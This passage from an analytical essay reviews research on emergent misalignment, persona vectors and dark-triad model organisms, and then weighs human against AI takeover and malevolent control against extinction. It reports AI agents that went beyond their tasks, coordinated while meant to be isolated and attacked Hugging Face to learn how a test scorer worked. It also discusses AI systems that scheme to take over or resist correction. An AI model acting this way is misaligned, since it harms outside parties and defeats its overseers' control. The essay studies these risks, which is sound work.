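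Later studies have replicated the effect in models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and thirteen training sets with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They left out questions on the subject of the training data, since one would expect a model trained on bad medical advice to give more of it. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect. Models with the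 same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so the overall rate is a poor guide to whether a model has become hostile, dishonest or merely careless.

Misalignment also varies a lot between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would be misaligned.

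Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure code and code for a security course on a model with 14 billion parameters, and the usual difference did not appear. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the total after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the security-course code. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment without fine-tuning, in which eight examples of harmful advice were placed in a model's prompt. Misalignment rates were 32 to 34 per cent when the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, and about 1 per cent when the same content appeared as documents. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful text written by people did not reliably cause the effect, but question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same text did.

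Several groups can produce emergent misalignment, and controls mostly rule out the obvious alternative explanations. But the effect depends on how the training examples are presented as well as how harmful they are, and human writing about cruelty does not seem to be enough by itself to cause it.

### The persona explanation

Surprisingly, flawed code can lead a model to praise dictators. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list into a few components from a very large set. Many of these components correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm.

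They compared the components before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked out the 1,000 of 2.1 million that had risen in the way they were looking for. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Ten components had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain, while subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the answers.

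One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad answers then makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such answers, so it also takes on their other behaviour.

A simple calculation shows how little evidence this might take. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1 per cent chance to its assistant being malicious, and that a malicious assistant would write flawed code half the time, while a well-meaning one would do so 1 per cent of the time. One piece of flawed code raises the chance of malice to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If a teacher had asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it, and the chance would have stayed at 1 per cent. Fine-tuning does not perform this exact calculation, but the analogy fits the result of the original security-course control.

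On a rival account, the changes that help a model with its narrow task also happen to alter its behaviour elsewhere, without involving a persona. Nadaf tested this by looking for the persona in a model before fine-tuning. He had the model process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the differences in its activations as directions. When he removed these persona directions throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent.

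This is good evidence that something like a persona exists before fine-tuning and can cause the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through that persona, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on. The measurements also all came from one model. Vetter and colleagues found similar components in all four of their models. When they added one component, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", to a well-behaved model, the model gave misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. They traced such components to web pages about villains and domination, although they used a public collection of pages because the developers have not disclosed their training data.

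In the Anthropic Fellows programme, Chen and colleagues (2025) started instead with a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, and looked for the corresponding direction in a model's activations, which they called a persona vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which uses the same technique, defines an evil persona as one that harms humans "out of malice and hatred" and takes satisfaction in their pain. This is much closer to sadism than giving bad advice about cars is. But such a vector captures what changes inside a model when it portrays an evil character. Just as a novelist can portray a torturer convincingly without wanting to torture anybody, a model might portray malice without having it, and the vector cannot show whether it does.

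The persona account also leaves a lot unexplained. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten components relate to sarcasm or fiction, so some of the "malice" may be closer to parody. Models fine-tuned by different groups develop similar directions, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) leaves open whether the same parts of each model produce the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still contested, because supporters of different theories have tested them on different models and data.

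### Training on personality questionnaires

A more direct test is to deliberately train malevolent traits into a model and see what else changes. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for the dark triad (the dark tetrad without sadism) in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A "model organism" is a model that researchers make misbehave to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease.

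Lulla and colleagues began with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In each training example, the model was asked how it would respond to a statement from a standard personality questionnaire, and the target answer was whichever of "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" gave the darker score. The researchers reworded some statements so that each option was the target answer half the time. There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements. They trained three versions of each model on one trait each and a fourth on all three. They trained four more versions of each model on the opposite answers, which made 56 models in total.

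The tests used a different questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, along with 20 moral dilemmas and six choices about honesty. In half the dilemmas, causing harm was wrong both in principle and in its results, and in the other half it would have led to a better outcome overall. Lulla and colleagues ran each test five times per model. These are the averages:

| Measure | Before | Machiavellian training | Narcissistic training | Psychopathic training | All three |
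|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Endorsed harm with no justification | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| Endorsed harm for a better outcome | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

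The results on the dilemmas are the most interesting, because the models were never told to endorse harm in training. On a separate empathy scale, where low scores indicate pleasure at other people's pain, the Machiavellian models' score fell from 4.64 to 2.39 out of 5. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower than before on all three dark traits.

The training did not produce three distinct personalities, however. All four versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, and the models trained to be Machiavellian turned out more psychopathic than those trained to be psychopathic. This looks more like a general shift towards being a bad character, roughly as the persona account would predict, and it parallels the human Dark Factor.

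Some of the shift may also be less impressive than it looks. The Short Dark Triad shares no statements with the training data, but psychologists designed it to measure the same traits, so a model that had learned to answer one such questionnaire would probably answer another in the same way. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models had become too biased towards short answers and were not much use for other tasks, which makes it difficult to say that they have a personality.

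They also claim, based on tests of 318 people, that the AI models resembled people with dark personality traits. Their statistical model predicted people's psychopathy scores fairly well, mostly from other questionnaires about empathy. But for narcissism it did worse than guessing the average score for everyone, so the human data had hardly any pattern for the narcissistic AI models to match.

### Spite, sadism and punitiveness

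Most of this research treats misalignment as a single problem, whether a model is hostile or just gives reckless advice. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that works on s-risks, is more interested in the difference. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness arise in language models and how to steer them. The agenda loosely defines a persona as a collection of tendencies that go together. It treats a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people as preferable to a malicious one.

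In its earlier empirical work, the Center on Long-Term Risk mainly measured traits that could lead to suffering through conflict between AI systems. It now also studies motives for causing suffering where there is no conflict. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) present personas as especially relevant where supervision is weak, for example when a model cheats during training and nobody notices. The centre expects that preventing malicious personas would reduce existential risk as well as s-risk.

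The Center on Long-Term Risk's results so far are mostly about emergent misalignment in general. In its review of 2025, it lists its part in the original study, another paper in which training on examples of cheating caused the effect, and a case study in which training on unpopular aesthetic preferences caused it, even though the data contained no bad behaviour. The review reports no findings on sadism or punitiveness.

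The centre has done experiments on spite, but had not published them by the time of the review. They examined whether a model becomes spiteful after learning to play constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the 2020 conjecture directly, and there is a good reason to choose such games. In the earlier notation, an agent values V = G + w × W, where G is its own score and W is the other player's. If the two scores always add up to 100, then

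V = G + w × (100 − G) = (1 − w) × G + 100w

An agent with any w below 1 will try to get the highest score it can. A selfish player (w = 0) and a spiteful one (w = −1) therefore play identically and earn the same rewards, so training cannot favour one over the other. The difference would appear only later, in a different kind of game. Given a choice between 60 points for each player and a split of 50 for itself and 10 for the other, the selfish agent would choose the first and the spiteful agent the second. Which kind of agent this training tends to produce will remain unknown until the centre or somebody else publishes results from such a game.

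### Deployed systems and the Hugging Face incident

In all of these experiments researchers chose the training data, often because they expected it to cause trouble. Malicious tendencies that developed by accident in a system people were using are much harder to find. The agenda's main example is Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which for a short time threatened users, quarrelled with them about the date and expressed jealousy of one user's wife. The centre thinks personas explain this, but it uses the episode to motivate research and offers no experiment to support the explanation. The threats are also weak evidence that the chatbot would have carried them out.

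Wang and colleagues describe a case in which harmful behaviour arose by accident at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4o used for internal tests, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made the behaviour worse. The fault was narrow, though, and the model was not hostile across the other questions.

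The most serious incident of 2026 does not fit the malevolence hypothesis well. In July, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on cyber-security tasks, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some agents' behaviour was also almost the opposite of spiteful, because they risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

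According to METR, the agents harmed Hugging Face as a means to an end. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway, as one would expect from agents that gave little weight to anything except their score. Hundreds of such agents could together cause serious harm even if none of them wanted to hurt anyone.

The evidence about the agents' motive is limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. They also lacked a small part of the relevant records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such inquiries to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. An agent's written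 reasoning can suggest what it was trying to do, but does not settle either question.

### Stable goals, enjoyment and power

A dictator with a lasting wish to hurt people would pursue it for years, through many different decisions, but the experiments mostly score single answers. A high rate of hostile answers to separate questions cannot show that a model would stay hostile from one answer to the next. If each answer had an independent 20 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of ten in a row would be about one in ten million. Answers in the same conversation are not independent, however, and a hostile persona might persist once it had appeared.

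The misalignment can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it from the insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests it is not a fixed goal. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly rapid recovery largely to differences in the length of the training answers. It reports that, after a correction for length, models could repeatedly be made misaligned and then aligned again. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which supposedly repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Researchers may therefore have underestimated how long some of these tendencies last.

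None of the experiments measures enjoyment. A model that says it likes other people's pain may only be continuing a pattern from its training, and there is no agreed way to tell whether it feels anything. This may not matter much for estimating risk, since a system that reliably preferred harm would be dangerous whether or not it enjoyed anything. But the experiments have not shown such a preference either. In Lulla and colleagues' honesty test, lying increased the liar's own payoff, so a selfish model would lie too. Adding a harmless option with a higher payoff would make the test better.

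Power is the hardest condition to reproduce. Researchers often ask models what they would do as ruler of the world, but the answers have no consequences, and the models might be repeating what villains say in stories. A more capable system could give a reassuring answer and behave differently once it had real control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could act on real computers, so their behaviour is more informative than answers to a questionnaire, but they were nowhere near having decisive influence.

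## Argument by comparison: takeover by a person or by an AI system

No experiment can show what a person or an AI system would do with decisive influence, so any comparison has to rest on how each gets its values and on which people or AI systems would seize power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, questioned a common assumption in AI safety work that a future under human control would be better. He called his comparison a rough research note and ended up leaning towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

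### What evolution and training reward

Natural selection favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and sometimes favoured cruelty. People also learn from experience that some selfish acts benefit them. Societies punish the worst of these acts, but nobody can watch a person constantly or read their thoughts.

Developers have more control over how an AI system turns out than anyone has over how a person does. A language model first learns from human writing, which contains plenty of selfishness and malice. Developers then reward it for answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless, and they can record what it does and much of its reasoning. Davidson therefore expects AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. He admits that training them to do so gets harder when they are more capable than their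 supervisors, because developers may accidentally reward a system for deceiving them about how well it has done.

However, rewarding good behaviour may not produce good values. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps the system in use until it can take over. If kind and scheming systems are equally likely to behave well in training, good behaviour is no evidence of kindness.

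This objection applies mainly to future systems. Another participant asked whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would turn nasty if somebody convinced it that it already ruled the world. A sceptic who had compared Claude to a covert narcissist conceded that the current version probably wouldn't. But ruling the world is very different from anything in a model's training, so good behaviour in other situations might not carry over.

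### The selection effect

The comparison should be between the people and the AI systems that would seize power, who may differ from the average person and the average AI system. Davidson illustrated this with a graph of two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values. The AI curve has a higher average but also a wider spread, because we know roughly what people care about and much less about what future AI systems will. If only agents with very bad values seize power, the wider spread can matter more than the higher average.

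Suppose, with invented numbers, that higher scores mean better values. AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only agents below −1 seize power. That threshold is one standard deviation below the mean for both, so each has about a 16 per cent chance of falling below it. For a bell curve cut at that point,

average among those who seize power = mean − 1.525 × standard deviation

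This gives 1 − 3.05 = −2.05 for AI systems and 0 − 1.525 = −1.53 for people. The AI systems that seize power are therefore worse than the people who do, even though AI systems are better on average.

The result is sensitive to the spreads, which nobody has measured:

| Assumption | AI systems that seize power | People who seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 2 for AI, 1 for people | −2.05 | −1.53 |
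| Standard deviation of 1 for both | −1.37 | −1.53 |
| Standard deviation of 2 for both | −2.05 | −2.28 |

If the human figures stay fixed, the ranking reverses once the AI standard deviation exceeds about 1.24. Davidson thinks that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those who seize power may well have strong dark traits, which would favour the last row. Much of the AI spread reflects ignorance, which research could reduce, whereas the human spread reflects real differences between people that will persist.

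### Restraint and good values

Davidson then objected to his own graph. Anyone with strong views about how the world should be has a reason to want control of it, even if those views are excellent. Respect for the law and for other people's freedom stops most people from taking control. The equivalent in an AI system is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A takeover would therefore mainly be evidence that this restraint had failed, and weaker evidence that the agent's goals were bad.

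The model can include this if takeover depends on restraint instead of values. Suppose that the least restrained 16 per cent of each group seize power, and that restraint and good values have a correlation of ρ. Then

average values of those who seize power = mean − 1.525 × ρ × standard deviation

A correlation of 1 gives the original result. At 0.3, the averages are about 0.09 for AI systems and −0.46 for people, so AI takeover is better again. If the correlation is the same for both, the ranking changes at about 0.66.

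There is no particular reason to expect a lack of restraint and bad goals to be correlated to the same degree in AI systems as in people. Callousness weakens a person's restraint and worsens his goals, so the correlation among people may be fairly high. For AI systems, a failure to train restraint suggests that training in good values also went badly, but Davidson notes that restraint could be unusually hard to instil. Even an AI system that wants people to flourish has a reason to resist correction.

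How someone gains control also matters. One commenter pointed out that if AI companies protect their models poorly, the person who seizes power may be someone who was willing and able to steal a model. With good security, the people in a position to take over would be less alarming, but any AI system that took over would still have schemed against its makers.

### Cruel rulers and alien goals

A single score for "values" also does not distinguish indifference from malevolence, since an AI system that only wants to make paperclips and a human sadist might both score very badly. Davidson thinks that people are more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge. An AI system with alien goals would have no such motive, and developers will try not to reward cruelty. A commenter added that making people suffer does not help with most goals, but that people have found many reasons to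 do it, from envy to religious dogma.

The main reason to think an AI takeover would be worse is the risk of extinction. Another commenter argued in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, whereas an AI system that doesn't act as its makers intended could have any of many goals whose pursuit would kill everyone as a side effect. A third participant replied that every ruler so far has needed other people. Hitler depended on his followers, the participant argued, and might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anybody with an AI system he preferred.

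The first commenter answered that most of what people want, beyond their physical needs, involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. This is a good argument that a human ruler would keep some people alive, but a much weaker one that those people would have good lives, since a ruler who wants to be feared would keep people alive to frighten them.

Davidson also doubts that AI goals would be very alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems learn, so an AI system would probably care about things that people recognise. Critics replied that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. A well-known example is a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. This shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but because rulers are familiar objects, it is little evidence that the goal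 would be incomprehensible. The commenter who raised the issue accepted this distinction, and said he expected stranger goals in more complex systems on intuition.

People might also do enormous harm by mistake, for example by mishandling threats between powerful agents. Davidson thinks AI has a very big advantage here, since a system able to take over would have to be extremely capable. But a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by following good AI advice, so the advantage depends on whether the ruler would follow it.

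Finally, one commenter argued that a human takeover might be easier to recover from, because people die and sometimes change their minds. Someone objected that a dictator would ask his AI system how to make his power permanent. The commenter agreed, but still thought a person would be easier to influence. Recovery is much less likely if the ruler uses AI to lock in his values.

### How hard alignment is

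One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the arguments in Davidson's note supported the opposite conclusion, though with a lot of uncertainty. He recalled that the question had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that he and others had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to give AI systems good values. The forum user evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affected how bad an AI takeover would be or only how likely it was, and evhub answered that it affected both.

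This creates a second selection effect. Suppose that easy and hard alignment are equally likely, and that the chance of AI takeover is 5 per cent if alignment is easy and 45 per cent if it is hard. Nine in ten AI takeovers would then happen when alignment is hard, which is when Davidson's reasons for expecting decent AI values are weakest. Someone could therefore agree with him about easy alignment and still expect most AI takeovers to be worse than most human takeovers.

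Another commenter suggested that people deciding whether to work on alignment should focus on borderline cases, where alignment only just succeeds or only just fails. A nearly aligned AI system would be more likely to keep some human values, which makes takeover by such a system look better. This may be the right comparison for that decision, but it would understate the harm from a typical AI takeover.

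### Training for success at tasks

Davidson's most important caveat is that a growing share of future systems' training may consist of automatically scored tasks, such as writing software or doing AI research. This training rewards a system for making steady progress and for avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. If a system with such drives took over, it might use the future for projects that people would find mostly worthless. Davidson still expected some training in kindness to have an effect, and so expected such systems to create a good deal of value. Evhub thought more training on automatically scored tasks would make alignment much harder.

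Davidson's premise that current models are "really nice and ethical" dates from January 2025, and he was thinking mostly of chatbots. Even then the evidence was mixed. One commenter who had looked at studies of language models in economic games guessed that Claude was more altruistic than the median Western person and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. The models had nothing to gain or lose in these games.

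The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the caveat better than the premise, because OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks. A model can be considerate in conversation and still break into someone's computers when it has a task to complete. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that good behaviour can be fragile.

However, the agents apparently attacked as a means to an end rather than out of cruelty, which fits Davidson's distinction between a lack of restraint and bad goals. The incident is a reason to expect AI systems to be less restrained than his description implies, and perhaps more indifferent to outsiders, but it provides little evidence about whether they would want people to suffer. It was also a single incident during a test.

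### Whether secure rulers have less reason to be cruel

People with dark traits often treat others badly because it gets them something. Davidson suggests that a ruler who already has total power and vast wealth would gain less from treating others badly, and might behave better once he was secure. Seth Herd developed this idea in 2026 in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Past rulers risked torture and death if they lost power, and their advisers often lied to them. A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would have neither problem. Herd thinks this security would tend to improve a ruler's character over decades or centuries.

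The earlier formula, V = G + w × W, illustrates the argument. Suppose that a nineteenth-century landowner could improve his serfs' welfare (W) by 100 units but would lose 20 units himself (G). If he gives their welfare a weight (w) of 0.1, the improvement is worth only 10 units to him, so he refuses. A ruler with superintelligent AI might lose only 0.1 units by providing the same improvement, and would then do so if w were above 0.001. On this account, a ruler needs only slightly more goodwill than ill will to help others, and Herd believes most people have that.

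The technology that lets a ruler be generous while giving up almost nothing also lets him hurt people just as easily if w is below zero. Security removes the practical reasons for cruelty, so what happens depends on the ruler's own preferences. Herd accepts this. Under the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent and of a horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent, while stressing his uncertainty. These are guesses, and his main historical example, Russian serfdom, rests entirely on answers from two AI models.

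In a written debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a forum user called cousin_it argued against Herd that people usually suffer more when their rulers are less accountable. For example, King Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time. Herd blamed the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need. Both explanations fit the case, since Leopold had more power over the Congolese and more to gain from abusing them.

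Cousin_it's better argument was that a ruler who needs nobody might prefer to replace his subjects with creatures he likes more. He might also impose a religion or an ideology on his subjects while believing he was doing them good. A wise AI adviser could object, but rulers have long liked yes-men and might demand an AI system that agrees with them. Herd replied that a ruler would have to ask for flattery deliberately and would remember asking. That may not trouble a ruler who sees nothing wrong with asking for flattery.

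Some motives also remain when a ruler is rich and safe. One participant observed that people who are already safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this was a concern, though a much milder one than fear of a violent overthrow. A ruler who wants to exploit people sexually also still gains by harming somebody, however rich he is.

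A commenter on Herd's essay objected that he had only shown that powerful people hurt others for profit or pleasure, which is what most people mean by evil. This is fair as a judgement of character, but Herd's claim is partly about conduct. A bad ruler with nothing to gain from hurting anyone may do less harm without becoming a better person. Herd's claim that security would also improve the ruler's character has much less support. Another critic compared the ruler to a three-year-old whose every wish comes true, and doubted that such a child would grow up well. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, and this ruler could avoid such setbacks indefinitely.

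A ruler may also not feel secure. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, yet his worst purges came in the later 1930s. His case does not refute Herd, because he could still have lost power, but it suggests that rulers can stay afraid after much of the original danger has passed.

### Whether one takeover would prevent the other

Davidson argued in the LessWrong post on *AI-enabled coups* that work against coups would be valuable even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people do it. A commenter replied that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. If so, making a human takeover more likely could be an improvement.

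Suppose that AI takeover has a 30 per cent chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of human takeover rises by one percentage point and the chances of all other outcomes fall proportionally, the chance of AI takeover falls by 0.3 points. The expected loss from AI takeover then falls by 0.3 per cent of the future's value, while the expected loss from human takeover rises by 0.1 per cent, a net gain of 0.2 per cent.

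Another participant doubted the proportional assumption. Someone staging a coup would have to rely on AI systems with little human supervision, since most people would oppose him. Misaligned systems could take power for themselves, so a successful coup would suggest that alignment was working and that an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The coup would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. If only 0.05 of the extra percentage point came from AI takeover, the same calculation would give a net loss.

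## Expected-value models: malevolent control weighed against extinction

The same kind of calculation can compare malevolent control with extinction, using a probability and a value for each outcome. Nobody knows these numbers, but working through the calculation shows which of them the ranking depends on.

### A model with three outcomes

Give a good future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and let v be the value of a future under lasting malevolent control. As on the earlier scale, v is above zero if people still lead tolerable lives and below zero if the future is worse than extinction. Measured against a good future, extinction loses 1 and malevolent control loses 1 − v, so

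expected loss from extinction = chance of extinction × 1

expected loss from malevolent control = chance of malevolent control × (1 − v)

Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a future under malevolent control v. With illustrative chances of 10 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for malevolent control, the expected losses are equal when 0.10 = 0.01 × (1 − v), which gives v = −9. A 10 per cent chance of a future that bad would cancel out a 90 per cent chance of a good one. In general, the break-even value of v is 1 minus the ratio of the chance of extinction to the chance of malevolent control.

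| v | Expected loss from malevolent control | Compared with the loss from extinction (0.10) | Chance of malevolent control, given survival, at which survival is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 7% | none |
| 0 | 0.010 | 10% | 100% |
| −1 | 0.020 | 20% | 50% |
| −10 | 0.110 | 110% | 9.1% |

The last column reflects an interaction between the two risks. Preventing extinction does not guarantee a good future, because the survivors may come under malevolent control. If q is the chance of that happening given survival, then

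value of survival = (1 − q) × 1 + q × v = 1 − q × (1 − v)

At v = −10, the value of survival is 0.89 if q is 1 per cent and 0.45 if q is 5 per cent. It falls to zero when q is one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, and is negative above that.

The interaction also moves the break-even point slightly. In the illustration, q is about 1.1 per cent, because the 1 per cent chance of malevolent control is part of the 90 per cent chance of survival. If preventing extinction makes good and malevolent futures more likely in their existing proportions, it is worth slightly less than the simple formula implies. Eliminating one risk would then be as valuable as eliminating the other at v = −8 instead of −9.

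Reducing q does much more good than letting humanity die out, so a negative value for survival is not a good argument for extinction. At v = −10 and q = 10 per cent, survival has an expected value of −0.1. Halving q raises the expected value to 0.45, while extinction raises it only to 0. Anyone who accepts such pessimistic numbers therefore has a very strong reason to work against malevolent control.

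### Risk reduced per unit of effort

These losses measure the size of each problem, but a funder needs to know how much risk their money would remove. Suppose $10 million could cut either the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points or the chance of malevolent control by 0.002 points. At v = 0, spending it on malevolent control would do twice as much good, even though the total expected loss from extinction is ten times greater.

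Work on the larger problem can also do less good. At v = −10, malevolent control is the larger problem in the table, but if $10 million reduced its chance by only 0.00005 points, the benefit would be 0.00055 points of value, a little over half the benefit of the work on extinction.

Small changes in probability can still be worth paying for. On Econlib (2008), Caplan put a value of $70,000 on a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating a risk, which implies that eliminating the risk would be worth $70 billion. He considered this a decent return on a couple of months' research, but added that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million threat to his own life.

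The value of extra money also depends on how much others already spend. 80,000 Hours estimates that think tanks and research institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year protecting democratic institutions. NATO countries spent almost $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and part of that helps to deter a conquering dictator. If even a small fraction of that military spending is effective, another $10 million will add less than it would if only think tanks and research institutes were working on the problem.

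Some measures reduce one risk while increasing the other. A global surveillance system might prevent engineered pandemics but also help a future dictator stay in power. If it cut the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, it would be worth having at v = −1 only if it raised the chance of malevolent control by less than 0.5 points. At v = −10, the limit would be about 0.09 points.

### Existential risk and broad improvement

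The main frameworks for long-term prioritisation differ largely in their assumptions about v and the value of an ordinary future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord ranks dangers by existential risk, which includes extinction, permanent collapse of civilisation and inescapable dystopia. 80,000 Hours has linked stable global totalitarianism to this framework. Since all three outcomes destroy humanity's long-term potential, the framework in effect sets v close to 0. A percentage point of risk of permanent tyranny then counts about as much as a percentage point of extinction risk, and extinction takes priority whenever it is more likely and equally easy to prevent.

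This approach avoids guessing how cruel a ruler would be, but it gives a drab, repressive world government about the same score as a sadist with a trillion victims. Someone using Ord's categories can still hold that some dystopias are worse than extinction, but has to add that judgement separately.

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished between targeted and broad attempts to shape the far future. Targeted work addresses a particular scenario, such as by developing a vaccine against one family of viruses. Broad work improves factors that matter in many scenarios, such as education or international cooperation. Beckstead asked whether some common set of broad factors reliably leads to better futures. Althaus and Baumann take up this question and think that malevolent leaders probably worsen such factors.

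In the model, a targeted project changes one probability, while a broad one may change several and also improve ordinary futures. At v = −1, a targeted project that cut the chance of malevolent control by 0.005 percentage points would gain 0.01 per cent of the value of a good future. A broad reform might cut the chances of malevolent control and extinction by 0.002 percentage points each, gaining 0.006 per cent. If it also made every good future 0.01 per cent better, its total gain would be about 0.015 per cent, more than the targeted project's. But most of that gain comes from the improvement to good futures, which is the hardest effect to measure, so an advocate could make almost any broad reform look best by assuming a slightly larger improvement.

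### Improving the future as well as surviving

William MacAskill gives more weight to how good the future is if humanity survives. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering people. If the future were equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, an event that made either outcome 79% likely would remove about a third of the variance.

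The events he has in mind include a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He is not confident that any of them will happen. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* presents them as reasons to work on steering the future as well as preventing extinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists the concentration of power and the lock-in of values as separate challenges, alongside AI takeover and highly destructive technologies.

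The three-outcome model assigns a value of 1 to survival without malevolent control. On MacAskill's approach, however, humanity may lose much of what it could achieve even without a tyrant. If an ordinary surviving future were worth only 0.4, extinction would lose 0.4 instead of 1, and the break-even value of v would rise from −9 to −3.6, so malevolent control would matter more relative to extinction. But raising ordinary futures from 0.4 to 1 would gain 0.53 in expectation, far more than eliminating either risk, so a follower of this approach might work on neither risk.

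In a 2020 remark quoted by Althaus and Baumann, MacAskill also said he was inclined to think that the rise of fascism and Stalinism was a bigger deal in the twentieth century than the invention of nuclear weapons, because of the danger of lock-in.

### Suffering-focused views

On suffering-focused views, preventing extreme suffering is much more important than creating happiness. Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor have written about what should take priority on such views. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a malevolent future that other people would value at −1 might be valued at −10, and even a 10 per cent chance of it would then give survival a negative expected value.

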